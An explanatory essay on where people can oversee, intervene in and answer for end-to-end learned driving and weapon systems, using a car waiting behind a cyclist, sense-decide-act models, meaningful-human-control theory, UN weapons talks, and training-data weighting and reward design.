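# Where human control can be exercised in end-to-end learned autonomous systems

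## What end-to-end learned systems are and what human control means

An end-to-end learned system is a machine in which one neural network, trained as a whole, turns sensor data into actions or into a path for the machine to follow. Developers now build some cars, robots and drones this way. The older design, which is still widespread, uses separate parts to find the objects around the machine, predict where they will go, plan a path between them, and control the steering or motors. Engineers can inspect and correct what each part passes to the next. A single network may have no intermediate point where they can do this, so it is unclear where a person can direct or stop the machine, and who can answer for what it does.

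### One chain or one network

A modular system is a chain of functions. If x stands for the sensor data, such as camera images and laser range measurements, the chain is

z = P(x), d = D(z), u = A(d).

The perception function P turns the sensor data into a description z, such as a cyclist ten metres ahead, moving at 13 km/h. D covers prediction and planning, and turns the description into a decision d, such as a path that stays in the lane. The destination is a setting inside D. The actuation function A turns the path into an action u on the steering, throttle and brakes. The points between the functions, z and d, are interfaces, where engineers have fixed the meaning of the signal in advance so that a person or another program can read or replace it. An engineer who suspects that P missed the cyclist can check z, or add the cyclist to z by hand and run D again to learn whether the rest of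 the system would have braked.

A fused network has the form

u = f(x, g),

where g is the goal, for example "turn left at the next junction". The numbers that the network computes on the way from x to u are its internal state. Anyone can cut the network at some layer and write f as two functions, one after the other, so as mathematics the chain is still there. What has gone is the agreement about what the numbers at the cut mean. No engineer decided that the four-hundredth of them stands for a cyclist, and it may stand for nothing that people have a word for.

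The difference comes from training. In a modular system, engineers program or train each part against a target of its own: people draw boxes around the objects in thousands of images, and P learns to reproduce the boxes. End-to-end training sets one target, at the far end. In the simplest version, imitation learning, developers record what human drivers did (call it u*) and adjust the network's parameters θ to shrink an error such as

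L(θ) = Σ ‖f(x, g; θ) − u*‖².

The correction then runs backwards through every layer. Suppose the early layers, with parameters θ₁, compute an internal state h, and the later layers compute u from h. The chain rule of calculus gives

∂L/∂θ₁ = ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂h · ∂h/∂θ₁,

so the early layers change in whatever way reduces the driving error. Nobody scores them on finding cyclists. Reinforcement learning works on the same principle but replaces the recorded human with a reward, for instance for making progress without a collision.

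Developers accept this because the interfaces of a modular system have drawbacks. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers tune perception to detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning. An error about a parked van across the street may count as much as the same error about the cyclist ahead. Interfaces also discard information. A detector typically passes on only a box and a label, as Kapse (2026) notes in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*. The planner doesn't receive the rest of the scene, such as a cyclist's glance over the shoulder. Mistakes also carry through to later modules, so one misread traffic light can produce a wrong path. Joint training lets the network keep whatever information helps it drive. But Kapse writes that engineers find it hard to trace a bad decision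 to its cause, and that the network needs large and varied data and handles rare situations badly.

### Degrees of fusion

The oldest end-to-end designs are the most thoroughly fused. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), from 1989, took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a laser range image of 8 by 32 points and one feedback signal about the brightness of the road. These 1,217 inputs fed 46 outputs that encoded how sharply to turn, and everything the network used about the road had to pass through the 29 hidden units in between. NVIDIA's 2016 steering network, PilotNet, applied the idea to a much larger network of the kind used for image recognition. It was trained on human driving and steered a car on real roads.

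Networks that only imitate steering have no input for instructions. The same picture of a junction can call for a left turn, a right turn or neither, depending on where the passenger wants to go. Researchers solved this by giving the network a high-level command along with the image. This command is the g in f(x, g).

UniAD, published in 2023, is in the middle of the range. It detects and tracks objects, draws a map, predicts motion and estimates which space is occupied, and it can display all of this. But its parts are trained together to improve the final plan. They pass learned vectors to each other, and the network decodes these vectors into the boxes and map lines that a person sees. These outputs resemble the z of a modular chain but are not quite the same, because deleting a box from the display would not change the vectors or the plan.

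Vision-language-action models, the most recent kind of end-to-end learned system, take images and text and produce actions, so people can state part of the goal in words. Some also write out their reasoning, but it is uncertain whether people can use that reasoning as an interface for control. Alpamayo, a 2025 driving model, learned from explanations that people wrote after watching driving videos. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga et al., 2026) objects that such training gives no direct evidence that the reasoning influences the decision.

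In 2026 researchers work mainly with the jointly trained and language-based designs. Guan and colleagues, who searched the literature up to June 2026, call the term "end-to-end" overloaded because many influential systems keep an internal bird's-eye view, set of objects or grid of occupied space, and some keep safety filters. They count a system as end-to-end if training couples whatever structure it has to the final driving behaviour. Bare camera-to-steering networks now serve mainly as a point of reference. The cars on the road are harder to classify. Guan and colleagues left out proprietary systems whose makers had published too little technical detail for a comparison, and Kapse describes the modular chain as widely adopted in industry. Perhaps only the maker of a particular commercial car knows how far it combines perception and decision-making.

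### A car behind a cyclist

A car follows a cyclist along a narrow two-way road with a double solid line, which the law forbids crossing. The oncoming lane is visibly empty. The car can either stay behind the cyclist or cross the line to overtake.

Suryana and colleagues took this scene from a video of a Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta, which stayed behind the cyclist for a long time. In their version, the lane is 3 metres wide and the car 1.8 metres, which leaves 1.2 metres for the cyclist and any gap. The cyclist rides at 13 km/h, with the car 10 metres behind, on a road with a 50 km/h limit. After 24 seconds the two have covered about 87 metres, which the car alone could drive in a little over six seconds at the limit. By then the wait has passed both the 10 seconds after which the researchers expect a cyclist to feel uncomfortable and the 15 seconds after which they expect a driver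 to grow impatient. In a harder version, another car approaches and would reach the overtaking car in 8.5 seconds.

The scene is easy to perceive, but the car has to balance the law, the cyclist's comfort and the passenger's time, with everyone's safety above all three, and people disagree about the result. A clear majority of the automated-driving experts whom Suryana and colleagues use as their reference recommend overtaking despite the line. In the interviews that *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) draws on, only one expert said outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Another thought that waiting beside an empty lane would look "stupid" to human drivers, and several expected the person in the driving seat to take over and overtake.

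In a modular car, an engineer who dislikes the outcome can look inside D for the rule or penalty attached to solid lines. In a fused network, the tendency to wait was learned from other drivers' behaviour and is spread over the parameters.

### Oversight, intervention and responsibility

Oversight means watching and judging what a system does, whether or not the watcher can change it. Intervention is an act that changes what the system does, such as an override, a stop or a new instruction. Some papers use the terms differently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts both monitoring and intervening as oversight. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates control from oversight mainly by time. Control acts before or during operation to prevent failures, while oversight reviews what has happened or works through policy. Separating oversight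 from intervention is useful because a person can easily be in a position to watch a system without being able to change what it does. For example, a passenger in a car without pedals or a steering wheel may have a screen that shows every object around the car, and so can oversee the wait behind the cyclist but has no way to intervene.

Both can happen on several timescales. Real-time oversight, as Gaube and colleagues call it, concerns a single output, such as this overtaking manoeuvre. Systemic oversight concerns patterns. If engineers notice over some weeks that their cars sit behind cyclists for minutes at a time, they can retrain the network. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, and an official exercising it might order the retraining.

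Intervention can also come long before the moment it affects. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a vehicle that waits for a human to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the human overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could correct. A person still has some influence over the braking because they can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux count this as intervention only if the person can inspect how the vehicle then behaves and revise the setting. They count a choice that nobody can revisit as design.

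Responsibility is about who must answer for the outcome. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing drones, sets out two conditions that moral responsibility usually requires: the person's actions caused the outcome, and the person understood the situation well enough. When no human meets these conditions, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap. Participants in the study who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the drone's crash than participants who had one. These reports of what people felt do not establish who was to blame, but they suggest that giving someone the title of overseer will not by itself make that person feel answerable.

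### Meaningful human control

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to the political debate over autonomous weapons. People who used it worried that a human could be present and still control nothing important, like an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Diplomats liked the phrase, but it had no agreed meaning. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold people responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. The paper extends this mechanism to include the machines that people act through, and arrives at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

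The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. If the reasons had been different, the system's behaviour would have differed to match. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves with the temperature but not when only the humidity changes. Engineers usually use "control" to mean a causal link through which a controller operates a machine. Tracking depends less on that link than on whether the system's behaviour varies with the reasons.

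A record of correct outputs does not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake by detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It would have misclassified a husky in snow. The car behind the cyclist could have the same flaw. It may wait because of the double line, or because most of the cyclists in its training data happened to be on roads where drivers waited. Its behavior would be the same in either case until the line became dashed.

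It is harder to decide whose reasons count. Designers' or legislators' reasons can qualify, not only the driver's. For automated driving, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect a system to comply with all the traffic rules that public authorities set, and sometimes with unwritten conventions. By that standard the car should wait, but most of the experts would not want it to. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) raises the possibility that the reasons, once weighed, may favour no single action. Tracking can therefore determine what the car should do in the cyclist scene only after someone has decided whose reasons it should follow and what it should do if those reasons favour no single action.

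The second condition is tracing. At least one human who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Suppose the engineers know that their network handles cyclists badly but think the driver is responsible, while the driver accepts responsibility but overrates the network. The car is then outside meaningful human control, because no one meets both requirements.

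Fusion makes both conditions harder to meet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask that a system be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to reasons, and in a modular car engineers can build that demonstration into an interface. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) simulates the cyclist scene with a supervising program that continuously scores how well the car serves each person's reasons. After 11.5 seconds, the driver's score for time fell below a threshold of 0.7, and the program had the planner compute a new path. The car overtook the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds, compared with 35 when it only followed. Methods like this need access to the system's intermediate decisions, but Suryana and colleagues observe that end-to-end models do not expose them. Their test for such models is to vary the inputs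 and observe the outputs.

Tracing depends heavily on what it means to understand a system's capabilities. Kozlovski asks whether it is enough to know how the system typically behaves or whether someone must know its inner logic, and notes that the theory deliberately leaves this vague. If knowing typical behaviour is enough, a person can meet the condition through thorough testing, but if someone must know the inner logic, it is doubtful that anyone meets it for a large fused network today.

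### What a control point needs

A control point is a place or moment at which a person can change what the system does. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things the person there must have: causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. At a control point, the first two mean that the person can affect the action and has information about what is going on. A stop button that does not work fails the first condition and gives its user what the paper calls a "pseudo-option". Self-control and fitting intentions depend more on the person than on the control point, although the control point can weaken them, as when a fleet of vehicles is so uneventful to watch that attention drifts.

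Two more requirements, authority and time, follow from a rule that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt: a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability, which includes tools and time. A driver whose car warns of a danger only at the last second still has the authority to act but too little time to use it.

A passenger behind the cyclist has plenty of time to intervene as long as the oncoming lane stays empty, and can get most of the information needed by looking through the windscreen. The passenger's authority is doubtful, since nobody in the car can waive a traffic law. The effect of intervening depends on how engineers built the car. In a modular car, a person or a program can replace d with a path around the cyclist, and A will steer along it. An end-to-end system, u = f(x, g), has no d to replace. A person can still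 change the network's parameters before the drive, the goal g, the internal state, or the action u before it reaches the wheels, and can sometimes take the wheel.

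## What sense-decide-act models of autonomy offer and miss

Engineers usually describe an autonomous machine as gathering information, choosing what to do, and then acting. They use sense-decide-act models to describe how these steps are divided between a person and the machine. A self-driving car built from separate modules follows the steps closely, so it is easy to see where a person comes in. A single network that does all the steps has no visible boundary between them. Whether a person can still control what it decides depends on what counts as a step, and the main models differ on this.

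### Robots that plan and robots that do not

Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s, is the standard example of sense-plan-act robotics. It turned camera images into a list of statements about rooms, doors and boxes. A planning program then searched for a series of actions that would reach the goal, and the motors carried them out. A person typed in the goal and could also correct a statement in the list or read the plan before the robot moved.

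The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that this sequence made robots slow and fragile. The world could change while the robot was building its model, and a failure in one part stopped everything after it. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), Brooks divided the robot's control system into layers that each connected sensors to motors. One layer made the robot avoid obstacles, another made it wander, and a third steered it toward distant places. The layers ran at the same time, and a higher layer could replace a lower layer's inputs or block its outputs. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that the central model and plan exist only in an observer's description of such a robot.

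These robots had no planning stage, yet people could intervene in them at many points. Brooks had designed every wire between the layers and knew what it carried, so someone could stop a robot from wandering by blocking the output of its wandering layer. A machine without a decision stage can therefore still have interfaces. A fused network also has no central plan, but nobody chose what its internal signals mean.

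### Boyd's loop

John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and later colonel, described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means interpreting what one sees through training, experience and culture. A pilot who completes the cycle faster than the opponent acts on more recent information. Humans originally performed all four steps. Military planners now use the cycle to ask which steps a machine could take over, usually because a machine would be faster.

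Boyd's final diagram, from the mid-1990s, includes arrows labelled "implicit guidance and control" that run from orientation straight to action, past the decision step. Short summaries leave these arrows out. A practised pilot who recognises a pattern turns the aircraft without weighing options. A network trained on human driving is closer to this shortcut than to the full cycle. Air forces have always had to control pilots who act this way, and they do it mainly through training, orders and rules about when to fire. The comparison is limited because a commander can question a pilot after the flight and punish one who disobeyed.

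### Four stages and ten levels

The most detailed of these models comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, divides a task into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. A machine can take over each stage to a different degree.

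For the decision stage, they used a ten-level scale that Sheridan had developed with William Verplank in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer lists all the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. From level 5 it can also act. A car at level 5 would propose crossing the double line to pass the cyclist and wait for the driver's approval. At level 6 it would announce the manoeuvre and go ahead unless the driver objected within a set time, and at level 7 it would overtake and then tell the driver. At level 8 it would tell the driver only if asked, at level 9 only if the computer decided to, and at level 10 it would ignore the driver altogether.

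The paper's main practical advice is to automate the stages unequally. Designers can safely let a reliable machine do most of the gathering and analysis of information. Where a wrong decision would have serious consequences, as in air traffic control, the machine should only suggest an option. People who leave decisions to a machine tend to lose track of the situation, trust the machine too much and get out of practice. The three researchers acknowledged that the stages simplify how people think and that real stages overlap in time. They offered the scheme as a design aid and did not claim that a mind or a machine must contain four parts.

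### The loop and three dimensions of autonomy

Discussions of weapons and AI policy mostly use a simpler scheme. A person is in the loop if the machine must wait for human input before continuing, on the loop if the person monitors it and can step in, and out of the loop if nobody can intervene. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) treats this as only one of three dimensions of autonomy. The others are the complexity of the machine and the kind of task it performs. A mine and a toaster are equally simple, and both leave humans out of the loop once activated, but their tasks are very different.

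Scharre and Horowitz prefer to describe autonomy along three dimensions rather than on a single scale of levels, because different writers' scales rarely match. They note that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already dropped the idea of levels. They also consider it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. A self-driving car may drive the whole route by itself while a person still chooses the destination.

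Fusion changes only one of these dimensions for a car, its complexity. Suppose a manufacturer replaces a car's modular software with a single network but keeps the pedals, the driver's duties and the permitted roads as they were. The command relationship and the list of tasks stay the same. Scharre and Horowitz report that some people reserve the word "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour nobody can directly predict by inspecting the code, which describes a fused network well. A regulator who asks only whether the driver is in, on or out of the loop will get the same answer for both versions of the car.

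### The same steps in weapons policy

Governments define autonomous weapons by the steps that a machine performs alone. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats the US Department of Defense definition as the standard one. That definition covers a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", including one that an operator supervises and could override. Lundgren and Wood note that it applies to purely mechanical devices as well as advanced AI, and to transparent systems as well as opaque ones. They think this makes it too broad, because it includes landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades. The breadth is useful for fused networks, because manufacturers can't escape the definition by merging the parts that select and engage targets.

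US policy does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the relevant directive, which his Pentagon office rewrote in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force. His main example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly but can switch it to automatic when more missiles or aircraft approach than a person could handle. Horowitz locates the human judgment in the commander's authorisation and the operator's decision to switch to automatic. He applies the same reasoning to an imagined missile that searches for its target with a vision algorithm and cannot be recalled after launch. On this account, the important human decision comes before the machine's cycle begins, so it doesn't matter whether the cycle has separate parts. How much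 people can decide before launch depends on the instructions and limits they can set.

The latest international text adds a step, identifying the target. On 4 September 2026, a UN group of governmental experts adopted a report by consensus after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can perform all of "identifying, selecting, and engaging" a target, with loss of life as the result and no intervention by a human operator. An earlier draft had dropped the word "identify". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records its return, and it appears in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December version of the draft.

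A small drone may use a single network to turn camera images into flight commands without ever producing the label "tank". If it reliably flies into tanks and avoids lorries, it can identify tanks in any sense the paragraph requires. Its maker could argue that it identifies nothing and so falls outside the paragraph, but the understandings that the group's chair put on record make that argument hard to sustain. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, and that a system's purpose or primary function does not matter.

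The chair also distinguished two ways of giving a weapon its targets. If the people planning an attack have themselves picked out a particular formation, they have determined a specific group of targets. If they give the weapon a class of targets, such as tanks, and it works out which objects to attack, it still counts as autonomous. An official can apply this test to a fused drone by reading the order people gave it, but cannot tell from the order alone whether the drone will keep to the formation.

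Networked weapons cause the opposite difficulty from fusion, because they spread the steps over many components instead of putting several into one. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, examines the new phrase "operating together", which replaced a requirement that the components be "functionally integrated". In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, one machine may find a target, another confirm it and a third fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the paragraph containing this phrase could then cover a sensor merely because it can contribute to an attack. With both fusion and networking, the steps still describe what the weapon does, but they no longer correspond to parts that an inspector could list.

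The wording about the human role has become looser over the same years. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) report that the UN group moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They favour "command" because they think "control" implies managing a robot's every move. Under command, a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and leaves the method to others. When the group finished its work, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and judgment do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

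The report then went to a Geneva conference of the treaty's 128 member countries. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Most countries favoured a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant and every decision needed consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that the planned instrument has no settled legal status. The conference president expects the talks to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation. For now, paragraph 25 is a non-binding "working characterisation", as its chair called it.

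### The argument from missing stages

The case against controlling fused networks can be put as a short argument.

- Access: to control a stage, a person must be able to read or replace that stage's output.
- Absence: a fused network has no output that belongs to a decision stage.
- Conclusion: nobody can control the decision stage of a fused network.

The argument looks strong because "stage" has two meanings. In the functional sense, a system has a decision stage if the system as a whole picks one of several actions in response to its situation. In the structural sense, it has one only if a distinct part picks the action and passes the result on.

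Absence fails on the functional reading, because the car could overtake the cyclist but follows instead, which counts as a decision. The network outputs the result of that decision, and a person or a program can read it, hold it back or replace it. How useful this is depends on the form of the output. Some networks output a planned path, which ordinary control software then follows. The path serves the same purpose as d in a modular car, so the only missing interface is z, the description of the scene. Other networks output steering and brake commands. An observer would need several seconds of these commands to recognise an intention to wait behind the cyclist, because a single command to brake slightly does not reveal it.

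Replacing the path that a fused network produces is the same kind of act as replacing d in a modular car. If replacing d counts as controlling the decision, rather than only overriding it, then replacing the network's path should count too.

Absence is true on the structural reading, at least for a network that runs from camera to steering with nothing readable in between. But Access is false on this reading, as a modular car shows. An engineer who lowers the penalty for crossing a solid line changes what D decides in the cyclist scene without reading or replacing any particular d. Retraining a fused network likewise changes its decisions without anyone reading or replacing an intermediate output.

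A defender of the argument could weaken Access to require only that people can check the effect of such a change. Engineers can check it from outside, as CARE-Drive does, by running the network through many versions of the scene. They would learn how the network usually behaves, but they could still be wrong about the next case. Reading d in one scene would not let them predict the next case with certainty either, though it would help them work out why the car behaved as it did.

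If "stage" means a structural part throughout the argument, the conclusion is only that nobody can control a part the network does not have. This leaves open whether people can control what the car does on the road. The argument seems to show more because a reader accepts Absence as a claim about parts, then reads the conclusion as a claim about behaviour.

Fusing the stages does, however, remove the ability to control decisions separately from perception, unless researchers can recover usable stage outputs from the network's internal state. Developers can change how a modular car makes decisions without changing what it perceives. They can't count on doing this with a fused network, because training the car to overtake more readily may also change how it represents cyclists.

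### The four stages behind the cyclist

The following table applies the four stages to the car that waits behind a cyclist while the oncoming lane is empty. Bold type marks the cells where a stage loses its meaning or no longer has a meaning separate from the other stages.

| Stage | Modular car | Fused car |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Cameras and lasers record the road. A person can inspect the recordings or add a sensor. | The same. |
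| Information analysis | P reports a cyclist 10 metres ahead at 13 km/h and an empty oncoming lane. A person can read and correct the report. | **No meaning as a separate stage.** The network computes an internal state, but no description that people have agreed how to read. |
| Decision and action selection | D compares following with overtaking and passes on a path. A person can approve the path, reject it or supply another. | **No separate meaning.** The final output reflects a choice, but a person cannot inspect the comparison behind it. Approval can apply only to that output. |
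| Action implementation | A turns the path into steering and braking. A driver with working controls can take over. | The same if the network outputs a path. **No separate meaning** if it outputs steering and braking directly. |

Designers of the modular car can set the level of automation for each row. They might automate the analysis fully and set the decision at level 4, so that the car describes the scene and recommends crossing the line, but the driver decides and steers. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens recommended this unequal arrangement for high-risk decisions. It requires an analysis that the machine can present to a person.

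The fused car produces the analysis and the decision together. Designers can still require approval for the final path, so the ten levels still apply to the two combined, but designers cannot choose a high level for one and a low level for the other. A driver in the car can compensate by looking through the windscreen and assessing the cyclist independently. A remote supervisor may have only raw video, and would have to do the analysis from the start in the time available for the decision.

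The contrast is smaller in some designs. UniAD displays boxes and a map, which would give the driver something to read in the second row. The driver could then oversee the analysis but not intervene in it, because editing the boxes or map does not change the path.

### Where to draw the loop

The in, on and out categories have lost favour even among people who work on weapons, mostly for reasons unrelated to fusion. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the US Department of Defense should stop using them. He begins with a point he credits to a defence official, that a person's place depends on which tasks the loop is defined to include. For example, a driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on and off, but is on the loop, watching, if it includes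 only the management of speed and distance.

The same disagreement arises over military systems, where more is at stake. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that will fly beside a crewed fighter and take general orders from its pilot. DiNapoli is tempted to describe that pilot as on the loop, but notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. The cyclist scene is just as hard to classify. A passenger who chose the destination but has no controls is in the loop for the journey and out of the loop for the overtaking manoeuvre, whether the car is modular or fused.

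DiNapoli has three more objections to the categories. They set no standard for the quality of a person's involvement, so an operator who approves everything without looking still counts as in the loop. They draw attention away from the work people do earlier, and encourage policymakers to add a human at the end of a process and consider the problem solved. They also poorly describe how people and machines work together. DiNapoli accepts that a loop can describe a single, isolated decision cycle. The objection about earlier work matters most for fused systems, because training settles so much of what they do.

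Horowitz, who helped to set out the categories in 2015, now suggests dropping them too. He thinks they imply a kind of continuous human oversight that even existing guided missiles do not have. DiNapoli proposes replacing them with meaningful human control, established by various means during development and use. Horowitz prefers to speak of human judgment and responsibility. He writes that the US government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it, too, implies an unrealistic amount of supervision.

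Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, attribute part of the confusion to mixing up two kinds of loop. Keeping a friend "in the loop" means passing on information, usually without expecting them to act. In a control loop, information flows from sensors to a controller and commands flow back. Wilson and colleagues accept that a person operating a robot remotely can be part of a control loop. But they find no such return path in software that only delivers decisions, and argue that "human in the loop" mostly serves to make those systems sound safe.

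A self-driving car does have a return path, whether or not its software is fused. If x is the sensor data at time t and u the action, the world supplies the next input:

x(t+1) = E(x(t), u(t), w(t)),

where E describes how the scene develops and w stands for what everyone else on the road does. Steering left changes what the cameras see a moment later. A person belongs to this control loop only if something the person does can change u. A passenger who has a screen but no controls is in the information loop and nowhere else. The distinction matches the one between oversight and intervention, and it describes the passenger's position more exactly than "on the loop" would.

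### Whose loop it is

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three steps but uses them to describe whoever is trying to be in control, which may be a person, a company or a whole society. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. Whoever sets the goals needs a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and can lose control if any of these functions fails. Sensing can be biased or late, decision-making can be rigid or freeze up, and an intervention can come at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

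People can complete this loop from outside a fused network. The car's maker might collect reports of long waits behind cyclists, decide that the waits are too long and retrain the network. The company would then have sensed, decided and intervened over several months without needing z or d. A driver with pedals can complete a similar loop in seconds. The argument from missing stages is about stages inside the machine, but on this account the people using the machine carry out the stages that control requires.

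A working loop is only one of four conditions that Chin and colleagues set for control. The one in control must also be able to set and revise goals, and the goals of the different parts must agree well enough. The fourth condition is "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for having enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in the way. Suppose the passenger behind the cyclist has only a stop button. The passenger can complete the loop by seeing the problem, deciding that the car should overtake and pressing the button. But stopping will not get the car past the cyclist, so the passenger still has no control over the outcome.

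The definition is broad, and a court could not use it to decide whether the passenger, the company or the traffic authority controlled a particular manoeuvre. Chin and colleagues say that control is always relative to someone and to some level, so the same event can leave one party in control and another not. For example, the company may control how its fleet generally treats cyclists while nobody controls what one car does on one afternoon.

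### What the models leave out

Sense-decide-act models are still useful for describing what a whole system does. Designers can use them to decide whether a person or a machine should do each task, such as choosing a car's destination, approving the crossing of a double line if approval is needed, watching the road, and taking over when the car fails. They can do this without examining the network's internals. Lawyers can use the models to ask precise questions, such as whether people or a weapon picked the target. Investigators can often answer that question from records of what was ordered and what happened.

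Sense-decide-act models are much weaker on training. The cycle begins when someone switches the machine on. By then the fused car already tends to wait behind cyclists, because of the recordings and training target engineers chose and when they stopped training. None of these choices appears in the cycle, although each may affect the overtaking decision more than anything a driver does during the trip. Modular cars also use trained parts, but where engineers wrote the rule about solid lines themselves, at least that choice is visible in D.

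The models also assume that an error belongs to a stage. Suppose the car pulls out although an oncoming car will reach it in 8.5 seconds. In a modular car, an engineer can read z. If z gives the gap as 15 seconds, perception failed, and if it gives 8.5, the planner accepted too small a gap. In a fused car the layers learned together, and their errors can cancel out. Imagine that overtaking is safe with a gap of at least 9 seconds, that the early layers represent every gap T as 10 per cent too short, and that the later layers have learned to accept any represented gap of 8.1 seconds or more. The car overtakes when

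0.9T ≥ 8.1, which means T ≥ 9,

so it behaves correctly. An engineer who found the mistake in the early layers and corrected only that would have a car that overtakes whenever T ≥ 8.1. It would now pull out in front of the oncoming car. Real networks are unlikely to be this tidy, but the example shows why asking which stage made the mistake can lead an engineer to the wrong repair.

There is also not always a moment of decision. The car behind the cyclist waits for 24 seconds. If its network produces a new path ten times a second, the car keeps following in all 240 outputs, and no single output is the decision to wait. A modular planner that constantly recalculates its path can have the same problem, although many planners choose between named manoeuvres, and a switch from "follow" to "overtake" is an event that a person can wait for. A rule that a human must approve each decision needs such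 an event. In a fused car, engineers would have to create one, for instance by having a separate program pause the manoeuvre whenever the proposed path first touches the double line.

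## Control through training data, objectives and approval

Developers settle much of a fused network's behaviour during training, and a safety manager or a public authority may then decide whether the car can go on the road. Neither form of control requires an interface inside the network. But training changes parameters that the network uses in many situations, so a developer who wants the car to treat cyclists differently cannot be sure of changing only that.

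### Choosing and weighting demonstrations

In imitation learning, developers decide whose driving the network should copy, on which roads and in what weather. They also determine, often unintentionally, how common each situation is in the training data. About three quarters of the scenes in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, show a car going straight. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested a small planner trained on this collection. The planner's paths differed from the human drivers' by an average of 0.75 metres when going straight and 1.07 metres in turns. The shortage of turns may explain only part of this gap, since turns are also harder to predict, and the planner's paths led to fewer collisions in turns than when going straight.

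Developers can make up for a shortage by giving rare cases more weight. Training then minimises

L(θ) = Σ wᵢ ‖f(xᵢ, gᵢ; θ) − uᵢ*‖²,

where wᵢ sets how much recording i counts. Take 100 nearly identical recordings of a car behind a cyclist. In 80 of them the driver stays in lane, and in the other 20 the driver moves 2 metres to the left to overtake. If each overtaking recording has weight w and the rest have weight 1, the sideways shift with the smallest error is the weighted average,

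(80 × 0 + 20w × 2) / (80 + 20w).

With w = 1 the car shifts 0.4 metres to the left. A developer who wants more overtaking might set w = 4, but the car would then shift 1 metre, which none of the drivers did and which may bring it dangerously close to the cyclist. A network that produces several possible paths, with a probability for each, can avoid this problem. Guan and colleagues include this type of output in their survey. In such a network, w = 4 would raise the probability of overtaking from 20 to 50 per cent. The developer would control how often cars overtake in scenes like this one, but not whether a particular car overtakes on a given occasion.

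### Setting a reward

In reinforcement learning, a person writes down what counts as good driving, and training searches for behaviour that scores well. A simple reward for the cyclist scene might subtract one point for every second of the trip and c points for crossing a solid line. In the earlier simulation, overtaking took 18 seconds and following took 35, so overtaking loses 18 + c points and following loses 35. Training therefore favours overtaking if c is below 17.

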